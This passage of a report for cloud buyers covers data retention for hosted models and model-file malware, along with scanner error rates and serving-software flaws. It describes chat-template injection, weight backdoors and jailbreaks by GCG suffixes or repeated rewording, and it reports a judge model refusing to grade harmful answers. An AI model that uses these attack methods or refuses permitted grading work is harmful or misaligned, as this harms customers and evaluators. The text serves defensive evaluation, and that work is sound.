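The sharing requirement no longer applies. AWS has rewritten the guide, and the version of *Data retention* online on 23 November 2026 calls provider_data_share "legacy". It says AWS doesn't share content with developers today, even for accounts that still have the old setting. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 now require a mode called aws_review, in which AWS keeps prompts and answers inside its own boundary for up to 30 days and its staff may review them. The lawyer's agreement would therefore not be shared with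 Anthropic, but someone at Amazon might read it.

The change had taken effect by 1 September 2026, when AWS began selling Fable 5.1 (AWS, 2026). Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* describes switching an account from the old setting to the new one that day.

Some loose ends matter to anyone with sensitive text:

- AWS doesn't explain in the guide whether prompts sent under the June terms actually reached Anthropic.
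- The guide names only the Fable models under aws_review. AWS's statement that it shares nothing with developers should cover Mythos too, but a Mythos customer ought to get that in writing.
- AWS says it keeps text for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its list of the models under this policy, gives 30 days as the minimum.
- On its abuse-detection page, AWS limits human review to text that a classifier has flagged. In the retention guide, it says staff may review "any request".

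Anthropic has also begun to offer an alternative to the 30-day rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, announced a system in which a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the text. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important.

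Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. AWS says this exemption runs through 31 December 2026, after which it will store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. It plans to let customers in the programme use their own storage and keys.

### Claude on Microsoft Foundry

A buyer on Foundry needs to know who operates a model as well as who owns the machines it runs on. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes an Azure-hosted version of Claude, in which Azure's servers receive the request and run the model, and an Anthropic-hosted version, in which Anthropic's infrastructure does both, possibly outside Azure. Anthropic sells and operates both versions and acts as an independent data processor for prompts and answers. DeepSeek has no such role in Foundry when Microsoft runs DeepSeek's weights.

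InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that European customers could choose global processing or a US data zone for Claude, but not a European zone. Foundry's deployment in Sweden had a Swedish address but used global processing, so the computing could happen anywhere. Automatic safeguards could also flag text for review by Anthropic, even in the Azure-hosted version. One practitioner said a big Dutch bank had forbidden Anthropic's models on Foundry for these reasons.

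It was hard to find out what the rules were. In April, Meyer (2026) asked in *Clarification Need*, a post on Microsoft's public forum, what data Anthropic kept from Foundry customers and whether Anthropic's own policy or its contract with Microsoft governed this. That month, Sondre (2026) asked when Claude would run on Azure machines in the EU. InfoQ found that a forum question about the European timetable was still unanswered in July.

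In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that European organisations would get Claude within Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, but only in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. A company that calls Claude through Foundry can't assume that the boundary applies.

Anthropic's 30-day rule for the Fable models applies on Foundry too. The customer sets retention for a whole Azure subscription, the account that groups and bills its services. A company with zero retention on its existing subscription must therefore create a separate one for Fable, unless Anthropic grants it the temporary exemption. Anthropic says that on Google's platform, the retained text stays in Google's cloud.

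The table follows the Munich agreement through each route.

| Route | Where the model runs | Copy kept afterwards | Who might read it | Main foreign legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's systems | In China, under its 2025 policy | DeepSeek | China |
| DeepSeek on Azure, global | Any Azure region with the model | Possible, for abuse monitoring | Microsoft | United States |
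| DeepSeek on Bedrock, in-region | Stockholm | No model-specific storage listed | Possibly AWS, in an abuse case | United States |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, June 2026 | An AWS Region | Up to 30 days; accounts of the place conflict | Anthropic | United States |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, November 2026 | An AWS Region | Up to 30 days, within AWS | AWS | United States |
| Claude on Foundry, July 2026 | Azure or Anthropic, worldwide or US | Depends on model and settings | Anthropic, if flagged | United States |

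### American law in European data centres

US authorities can demand data from five of the six routes, including the Amazon route that stays within Stockholm. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a US cloud company to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the company stores it.

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court's order doesn't by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The transfer must rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or another ground in the regulation. A host could therefore face an American order to disclose data that the GDPR forbids it to send. The host can ask the American court to withdraw or narrow the order, but the customer has no guarantee that the host will succeed or even be allowed to tell the customer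 about it.

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

Amazon has responded to such worries with a separate European Sovereign Cloud, which has its own European companies and staff. Its American parent still owns it, so it is legally debatable whether an order to the parent would apply to the data.

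American and Chinese law differ on government access to data. US prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of communications, and American companies fight such orders in open court. An American host is a real improvement over a Chinese one for a European firm worried about commercial espionage by China, but much less of one for a European government worried about pressure from Washington.

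Storage also affects the legal question, because a host can't hand over a prompt if it kept no copy. Zero retention may therefore protect the Munich lawyer better than a data centre in Sweden does. The 30-day rule for Fable 5 leaves copies that an investigator could request.

### What a customer can verify

Most of the evidence for the hosts' claims comes from contracts. Microsoft and Amazon promise to handle data in certain ways, and customers can sue if either company breaks its promise. Both have a lot to lose, since banks and hospitals store far more with them than AI prompts. This is decent evidence of what the hosts intend and have reason to do, but a contract can't show where a particular prompt went.

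For a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm audits a company's security controls, often by testing samples over several months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company's system for managing information security meets an international standard. Microsoft and Amazon give customers access to their reports. The scope of each report matters, because a report on Azure doesn't cover Fireworks' machines, and a report on Bedrock from before June 2026 wouldn't have examined provider_data_share. An auditor also wouldn't normally follow one customer's text through the system.

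On Bedrock, a programmer can look up which retention modes a model permits. If the list includes "none", AWS says it stores nothing from that model under the retention rules. An administrator can write a policy that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing a mode that allows storage or human review. The retention setting applies to one Region at a time, so a firm that has chosen zero retention in Stockholm must choose it again in Ireland.

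AWS introduced the data-sharing setting when it launched Fable 5, without warning security teams. InfoQ reported that part of Bedrock recorded changes to the setting under a different label in AWS's activity log, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee who turned sharing on.

Storage rules also vary by developer on the same host, so a customer can't assume that one model's rules apply to another. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps text only if a classifier flags it, and then for up to 30 days. OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt. For the Fable models, AWS keeps all text.

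An Azure customer with permission to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can check whether it is off by looking for a field called ContentLogging in the account's technical settings. According to a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the field appears with the value "false" only when storage is off, so a missing field means that monitoring is still active. The guide covers Azure's OpenAI service, so a customer using DeepSeek on Azure would need to ask Microsoft whether the same check applies.

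All of these checks rely on the host's own report of what it is doing. The customer can see that Azure has recorded an instruction not to store prompts, but can't search Microsoft's disks for copies. Managed compute allows a stronger test because the customer has dedicated machines and can block their outgoing connections, watch the network traffic and confirm that the model still works. This would be good evidence that nothing goes to DeepSeek, though the customer would still be trusting the host with the hardware.

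### The operator or the maker?

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that the safety of an AI model depends on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, not on who makes the model, Semafor reports. The cases here support her on the confidentiality of prompts, since a buyer who looked only at the developer's nationality would have picked the wrong model as the riskier one. DeepSeek's weights on Bedrock send nothing to DeepSeek, while the June terms for an American model on the same host required sharing text with its developer.

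In Foundry's Azure-hosted version of Claude, Microsoft owns the servers and Anthropic operates the model. A buyer has to ask about both companies and anyone else who can open the stored text.

The usual reply to Sacks is that a server's location doesn't affect how a model behaves. The same weights will give the same slanted answer or write the same insecure code in Stockholm as in Hangzhou. Even Microsoft, in its post arguing for secure hosting, tells customers to test each model's behaviour as part of their complete system. This reply doesn't refute Sacks on data, but it does show that "safety" is too broad a word for what she has established.

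A model's behaviour can also expose data when a customer gives it tools. Microsoft promises that customers' data won't leave their part of Azure "unless the customer designs their system to do so", and many customers do this by connecting a model to email or a web browser. Even if the Munich firm ran DeepSeek in Stockholm with zero retention, the model could reveal the deal by including the price in a web search about the buyer.

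## Scans of model files and serving software

To offer an open model, a host downloads files that someone else made and opens them on its own machines. A serving program, often free software from another group, reads the files and handles customers' requests. Malicious code can get in through the files or a flaw in the program. Security teams have dealt with infected files and buggy servers for decades, so they understand this risk better than the other dangers of a hosted model.

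### How a model file can run code

Saving a trained model writes it to a file, and loading it rebuilds it in memory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides file formats into data-based ones, which store only values in a fixed layout, and code-based ones, which store instructions for rebuilding the model.

The most common code-based format is pickle, Python's general tool for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one. Most of them do routine things like adding a number to a list, but some can fetch a function installed on the computer and run it. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore open a connection to an attacker's server before the model answers any prompts. Safetensors, a data-based format, has no such instructions, and the loader just reads the numbers into memory.

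Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had all published pickle files. Large language models now usually come as safetensors, the format Bedrock requires from customers who import their own models. Pickle is therefore more of a problem for the older and smaller models in a catalogue.

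Even a safetensors release can include code. If a model has a new design, a serving program may need Python files from the developer to build it. Serving programs usually have a setting, often named trust_remote_code, that blocks these files unless the user allows them. A host that allows them trusts the developer's code as it would any other program.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a short program that turns a conversation into the single continuous text a language model reads, with markers for who is speaking. In GGUF, a data-based format, the template is stored in the same file as the weights and loads automatically, and anyone can change it with ordinary editing tools, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026).

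In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that one function of the serving program SGLang ran templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. A crafted model file could run any code on the server, even if the file was in a data-based format. SGLang's maintainers didn't respond while CERT/CC was preparing the warning, but the project merged a fix on 29 April, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. Two other serving programs had already fixed the same weakness, llama-cpp-python in 2024 and vLLM in late 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026).

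### The four checks behind Azure's scan label

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it would run HiddenLayer's Model Scanner on third-party and open models before adding them to the curated part of its catalogue. HiddenLayer is a company that sells security tools for AI. Its vice-president Hiep Dang co-wrote the announcement, which lists four checks:

- Malware analysis looks for malicious code embedded in the model, such as an instruction that starts another program during loading.
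- Vulnerability assessment looks for flaws in the public register of known vulnerabilities, where each has a CVE number, and for "zero-day" flaws that aren't yet publicly known.
- Backdoor detection looks for signs that the model can run arbitrary code or make network calls.
- Model integrity examines the model's layers and tensors (the grids of numbers that hold the weights) for tampering or corruption.

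Buyers could easily misread Microsoft's third check, "backdoor detection". In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a machine, and code that contacts an outside server is good evidence of one. A weight backdoor changes the text a model produces when a trigger appears, with no extra code or network call. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the check would find a backdoor of this kind.

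The integrity check also probably wouldn't detect an unwanted behaviour that the developer trained into the model before releasing it, because the file would be intact and exactly as the developer intended. Microsoft doesn't explain how the scanner recognises tampering, though a damaged file or a tensor of the wrong shape should be easy to spot.

HiddenLayer (2024) said in its press release that the scan provides "verification" that models are "free from" vulnerabilities, malware and other signs of tampering. No scanner can verify that, as Microsoft acknowledged in its later security post. The press release also lists Microsoft's venture fund, M12, among HiddenLayer's investors, so Microsoft isn't a disinterested judge of the scanner. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate.

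At launch, the scans didn't cover models that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), models imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models such as OpenAI's. Microsoft has since built a separate scanner, still in preview, for models that customers upload to Azure Machine Learning. According to Microsoft's *AI model security*, it looks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets such as passwords. It can't scan files larger than 10 gigabytes. It runs once a week, so a customer who doesn't also start a scan when building the software could use an infected model for days before the next scan.

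### How often scanners are wrong

Two studies from late 2026 measured how well free model scanners work. Neither tested HiddenLayer's scanner, which may be better or worse, but the results show why scanning models is hard.

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it uses with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. But the same function can be used to rebuild a legitimate model or to launch an attack. Attackers can also use a function that isn't on the list of dangerous ones, or package the file so that the loading program can open it but the scanner can't.

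In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) first ran several tools on an existing test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites over six weeks in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they found it.

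| Scanner | Malicious files missed (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) | Share of the 41 live malicious models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 100% |

ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, runs the model and monitors what it does to the operating system, such as opening files or connecting to the internet. Ali and Case used ModelShield to find the 41 models in the last column, so its perfect score there means little, and nobody knows how many others it missed. It missed 37 files in the test set, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when run, and many just printed a message.

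ModelScan and PickleScan did well on the old test set and much worse on live models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed only 5 of the 84 test files but 44% of the malicious models that Ali and Case found in the wild. A good score on known samples is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will catch new attacks.

Because malicious models are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files, or 6.3%. At that rate, it would raise about 6,700 false alarms across the 105,000 Hugging Face models in the study while finding 23 of the 41 malicious ones. The real number of false alarms would be lower, since the harmless test files all used pickle and many uploads don't. Even so, a team that has to check hundreds of alarms for each malicious model will probably start approving flagged models without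 checking them.

Qin and colleagues found an even higher false-alarm rate. In their sample, PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it successfully scanned, or about 25%. The researchers also examined by hand the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. None of the three scanners they tested could finish scanning seven files that used known packaging tricks.

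The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the result looks like an attack. The default judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open model. In a test set of 1,051 models, DITTO detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It will probably do worse elsewhere, because the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included attacks they had designed DITTO to catch.

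A file may also get a clean label because the scanner can't check its format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two demonstration attacks that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" although none of its scanners supported the file format. An earlier study, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in unsafe formats, mainly because it checked only pickle and related formats. The unflagged files weren't necessarily malicious, but users got no warning that they could be.

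A buyer who sees a scan label on an Azure model card should therefore ask which formats the scanner reads and whether the scan finished. In a safetensors model like Kimi K3, malware is least likely to be in the weights, so it matters more whether the scan covered the template and any custom code.

### Unscanned models and reused names

Microsoft scans only the most prominent models in its catalogue. In March 2025, Ng (2025) posted a question on Microsoft's public forum, *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, about a model that hadn't been scanned even though it was one of the most downloaded on Hugging Face. The model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small program for comparing sentences. Ng, whose profile identifies him as a Microsoft employee, asked whether the missing scan made the model unsafe and whether Microsoft did any other security checks.

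Ng also asked whether Azure downloads such a model from its original source when a customer deploys it, or keeps a copy. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published research that year showing why this matters.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name. When an author deleted their account, somebody else could register the author's name and upload a different model under the same model name. Software that fetched the model by name alone would then get the replacement.

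Unit 42 found abandoned names of this kind still listed in Microsoft's catalogue and in Google's Vertex AI, the platform that includes Model Garden. On each platform, the researchers took over one name and uploaded a model containing code to give them remote access. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, the code ran and let them into the environment serving the model. They removed the code after the demonstration.

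The Vertex AI models had a green check mark, which meant Google had verified that they could be deployed there. The mark stayed with the model's name after the original files were gone. A malware scan has the same weakness unless its result is tied to a particular copy of the files.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither its report nor SC Media's account mentions a fix by either company. Microsoft may have made a change without announcing it.

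Customers and hosts can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model, rather than whatever currently has its name, or by keeping a scanned copy in their own storage. The risk is small for DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers still control their accounts, but greater for the thousands of minor models that a catalogue takes from Hugging Face.

### Flaws in the serving programs

Even if a host checks a model's files perfectly, the program that runs them may have a security flaw. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving programs, had three related flaws within months.

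In December 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that vLLM could download and run Python code named in a model's settings even when the user had forbidden this. Version 0.11.1 fixed it. A second flaw of the same kind let the code run as the server started, before any customer had sent a request. Version 0.14.0 fixed this flaw, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-22807*. The security company Rapid7 then listed a third in version 0.14.1, where the code for loading two model families, one of them Kimi K2.5, ignored the user's setting.

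Rapid7 doesn't suggest that any cloud host was affected, and an attacker would have had to get a malicious repository loaded. But even a host that had promptly installed both earlier fixes would have remained exposed. Amazon's scans of its containers should find old versions with known flaws, but they can't be expected to find a flaw nobody has reported.

Flaws also spread when programmers copy code. Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, found the same mistake in serving software from Meta, NVIDIA, vLLM, SGLang and Modular. The programs accepted pickle data over a network without checking who had sent it. The affected SGLang file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its version in October 2024, and vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular followed in May and June 2025. Oligo described SGLang's fixes as incomplete.

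SGLang's own list of adopters includes Microsoft Azure, AWS, Google Cloud and Baseten, according to Oligo. That doesn't establish which products use it, or whether the hosts have changed it. Still, SGLang's problems continued well into 2026:

- In May, CERT/CC reported three more flaws, with no patch yet available. One let an outsider write files anywhere the server program could.
- In July, CERT/CC listed another six. One involved loading weights from a Hugging Face repository, and another got around an incomplete list of forbidden pickle functions, the same weakness that lets malicious files past scanners.

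Related software also had flaws. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported an unpatched flaw in LMCache, an add-on often used with vLLM. In late November, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) described a flaw in an optional part of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on private machines. The llama.cpp developers had released a fix two days before the flaw became public.

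Many of these flaws are dangerous only if an attacker can connect directly to the serving program. A competent cloud host prevents this by putting its own gateway in front of the program, so a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 may overstate the danger there.

A gateway helps less when harmful requests look normal. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent vLLM and SGLang many valid requests while varying their timing and overlap. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the programs' developers confirmed ten of them.

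The most worrying problems involved the KV cache, where a serving program saves intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. A bug let one request reuse saved work from another, and in one example the model confidently gave a user a value from somebody else's prompt. In another test, one request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of their answers. The server didn't crash or report an error in either case.

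Zhao and colleagues ran these tests for eight hours on each program, using a very small Qwen model. They didn't test a commercial cloud service or show that an attacker could steal a chosen document. Their results still give customers with very sensitive text a reason to consider managed compute, where the server handles no other customer's requests.

### What isolation adds

Because scans will miss some threats, hosts also limit what hostile code can do once it runs. Microsoft treats each model's virtual machine on Azure as potentially hostile. To do serious damage, malicious code there would have to find valuable data or passwords inside the machine and send them out, or break into another system. Amazon's network isolation on Bedrock is meant to stop code from sending data out.

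In a demonstration on Google's platform, Unit 42's researchers reached a dedicated container with limited access to anything else, so the isolation contained them. But their code connected from that container to their own servers, which means outgoing traffic wasn't fully blocked. An attacker could have used the same connection to copy customers' prompts.

On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the customer's running copy of the model. Unit 42 called this an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. Microsoft's own infrastructure may have been safe. The damage would have depended on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do, so customers on managed compute should give the endpoint as few permissions as possible and block outgoing connections it doesn't need.

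Isolation can't stop harmful text, because the service exists to send text to the customer. Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to write maintenance scripts, which the bank's own software runs every night. If the model writes a script that deletes the backups, the script runs on the bank's servers with the bank's permissions, and nothing unusual happens inside the host's virtual machine.

An attacker might be able to cause this without changing the weights. A doctored chat template could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, and a scanner that looks for executable code may not flag an extra sentence of English. Comparing the template with the developer's original would reveal the change. If the original was already malicious, the bank's best protection is in its own software, which could run each script on a test machine first and require a person to approve anything that deletes data.

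## Refusal benchmarks and red teaming by the host

Testers have to prompt a model to find out whether it will help someone write ransomware, because a file scan can't show this. They can run a benchmark, in which they send many models the same list of harmful requests and count how often each one complies, or they can spend days red teaming a single model. Microsoft does both, but customers mostly see the benchmark results.

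### The Foundry safety leaderboard

In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) announced a ranking of models by how well they avoid producing harmful content. Microsoft already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. A chart plots safety against quality, and five smaller leaderboards cover particular risks.

In April 2026 the leaderboard was still a preview, and Microsoft's documentation described much the same method. Microsoft chooses which models to include and gives priority to those it sells directly, so a minor model from the partner tier may have no score. The scores appear in the Foundry portal, and the documentation explains only how Microsoft calculates them.

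The main ranking uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote after studying the usage policies of four AI companies. Foundry uses the three kinds that consist only of text:

- The 200 standard requests need no background. A typical one might ask for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types.
- The 100 contextual requests come with extra text. One gives a voter's profile and asks for a personal email persuading her that Republicans had stuffed ballot boxes.
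- The 100 copyright requests ask the model to reproduce protected works.

Contextual requests are closer to what a real wrongdoer might want. One of the researchers tried to fulfil 20 of them using Google, spending ten minutes on each, and succeeded with none. The same test on two older benchmarks succeeded about half the time. Models also complied with contextual requests more often than with standard ones.

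Microsoft's *Select models using benchmarks*, a training page for customers, describes the contextual group differently, as requests about misinformation, harassment and bullying. But HarmBench groups requests by form and classifies their topics separately. A customer who relied on the training page could mistake a good contextual score for evidence that a model rarely harasses people.

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

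attack success rate = harmful completions ÷ harmful requests

A model that complies with 12 of 400 requests has a rate of 3%, and lower is better. For most requests, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. The score therefore measures the model's willingness to comply, not its skill or how much damage its answers would do. The copyright test is stricter because the answer must contain the protected text.

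Microsoft combines the three groups into one safety score, which can hide a weakness in one of them. A model that refuses every standard and copyright request but complies with 20 of the 100 contextual ones would have an overall compliance rate of only 5% if every request counted equally.

### ToxiGen and WMDP

Two of the smaller leaderboards measure what a model can recognise or knows, which is easy to confuse with what it will do.

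*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful. The researchers generated the statements with OpenAI's GPT-3 to train and test hate-speech detectors. Almost none contain slurs or swearing, so a detector can't rely on a list of bad words.

Foundry has the model sort a sample of these statements into hateful and harmless. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged statements that really are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful statements the model flags):

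F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model flags 90 of 100 hateful statements and 30 of 100 harmless ones, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 score, where higher is better, is about 0.82. The score is useful to a company that wants a model to moderate comments, but a model that recognises hate speech may still write it on request.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts wrote questions close to what an attacker would need to know and removed the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

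A higher WMDP score means more potentially dangerous knowledge, so lower is better for safety. Li and colleagues say a model with a low score probably can't help much with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to turn facts into a working plan. It may also refuse to try. Capable models will probably score high because they know a lot of science, so a customer who insisted on the lowest score could end up with the least useful model.

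| Benchmark | What the model does | Measure | Better result | Microsoft's content filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Responds to harmful requests | Attack success rate | Lower | Off |
| ToxiGen | Identifies hateful statements | F1 score | Higher | Off |
| WMDP | Answers questions on sensitive science | Accuracy | Lower | On |

### How precise the scores are

A model that refuses all 400 HarmBench requests could still have a failure rate above zero on similar requests. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 400 independent requests is (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. So 0.75% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A perfect score is consistent with up to about 7,500 harmful answers per million such requests.

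This bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those 400. Researchers wrote HarmBench's requests, which therefore aren't a random sample of what criminals type. A perfect score gives no such bound for requests in a rare language, at the end of a long conversation or in a form designed to trick the model. The bound is also looser for the smaller groups, at about 3% with no failures in 100 contextual requests.

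Small differences between models' scores may be due to chance. If one model fails 16 of 400 requests (4%) and another fails 24 (6%), the 95% margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points either way when the results are treated as separate samples. The models could therefore be equally safe. Comparing them request by request would be more precise, but customers would need the individual results. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) fairly criticises Microsoft for not giving such margins, though Enkrypt sells competing tests.

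A program usually judges the answers, and its mistakes affect the score too. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, a model that refuses everything will appear to fail about four of the 400 requests. More generally:

expected score = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge can still report compliance rates of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, and if the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%. All six researchers work at Microsoft, whose leaderboard makes this kind of comparison.

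A language model used as a judge may also refuse to grade answers. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tried several models as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench answers because it often refused to assess harmful text.

Some benchmarks also contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier set of 160 requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers those gets a worse score without being more dangerous. Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid this in HarmBench by removing requests that many people would make for good reasons.

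### Trying again

A low success rate per attempt can still mean poor protection against someone who rewords a refused request and keeps trying. If each version has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts may not be independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that a model complies 1% of the time with every request, or that it always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. Repeating a request helps an attacker a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second, but both cases produce the same attack success rate.

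Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models by collecting 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under many settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% under most settings. But as the model's word choice became more random, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because fewer requests had almost no chance of success and a small chance on each try makes at least one success likely over many tries.

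In another test, researchers repeated each of 160 requests 50 times with the randomness set very high. The smaller Llama 2 model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. Plain repetition did nearly as well as a sophisticated attack, although the two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

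Published attack success rates can differ greatly because researchers allowed different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own attack as a success if the best of 392 answers was harmful, but allowed the rival only one answer per request.

### Direct requests and disguised ones

Microsoft sends HarmBench's requests as written, without trying to trick the model, so "attack success rate" is a confusing name for Foundry's score. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare methods of attack. They tried 18 methods on 33 models and found that none worked on every model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one. One method, GCG, adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to the request, which a program has chosen to make the model more likely to comply.

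*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says HarmBench's main purpose is to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests under adversarial pressure. Foundry uses the same requests without that pressure, and this can change which model looks safest.

Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench, first with direct requests and then with GCG's additions. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers. Scores were on average 25.9% lower with the additions. Five of the nine models show how the ranking changed:

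| Model | Direct requests | Requests with GCG additions | Rank among the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 1st, then 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 2nd, then 4th |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 3rd, then 6th |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 4th, then 2nd |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 6th, then 3rd |

A customer who used the direct scores to choose between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini would have picked the one that was easier to attack. These models are old, but the problem isn't limited to them. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single requests with longer conversations and found that the two tests ranked models differently. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security.

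Two results labelled "HarmBench" may come from different tests. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, notes that Stanford's HELM project sends the requests directly and uses its own grader, whereas the original evaluation used 16 attack methods on text models and a different grader. Microsoft also sends direct requests but uses HarmBench's graders, so its scores come from a third version of the test.

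The Stanford entry also marks HarmBench as "saturated", meaning top models score too well for it to distinguish between them. HarmBench's requests are public, so developers can train models to refuse them. Its rules forbid training on the test questions, but a host can't tell from a score whether a developer followed the rules.

Microsoft acknowledges that no single open benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that many are saturated or don't match the risks they are meant to measure. Scores could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Microsoft is much less careful on its training page, where it tells customers that safety metrics "ensure models don't generate harmful, biased, or inappropriate content", even though a test can only detect such content, not prevent it.

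Enkrypt also points out that the leaderboard has no test for demographic bias, self-harm or insecure code, and treats a mild breach of policy the same as instructions for serious violence. It lists weapons and criminal planning as missing too, but HarmBench has categories for chemical and biological weapons and for illegal activities. Direct requests are still worth testing because many people who want something harmful will just ask for it, and a model that readily complies has a serious problem regardless of how it responds to attacks.

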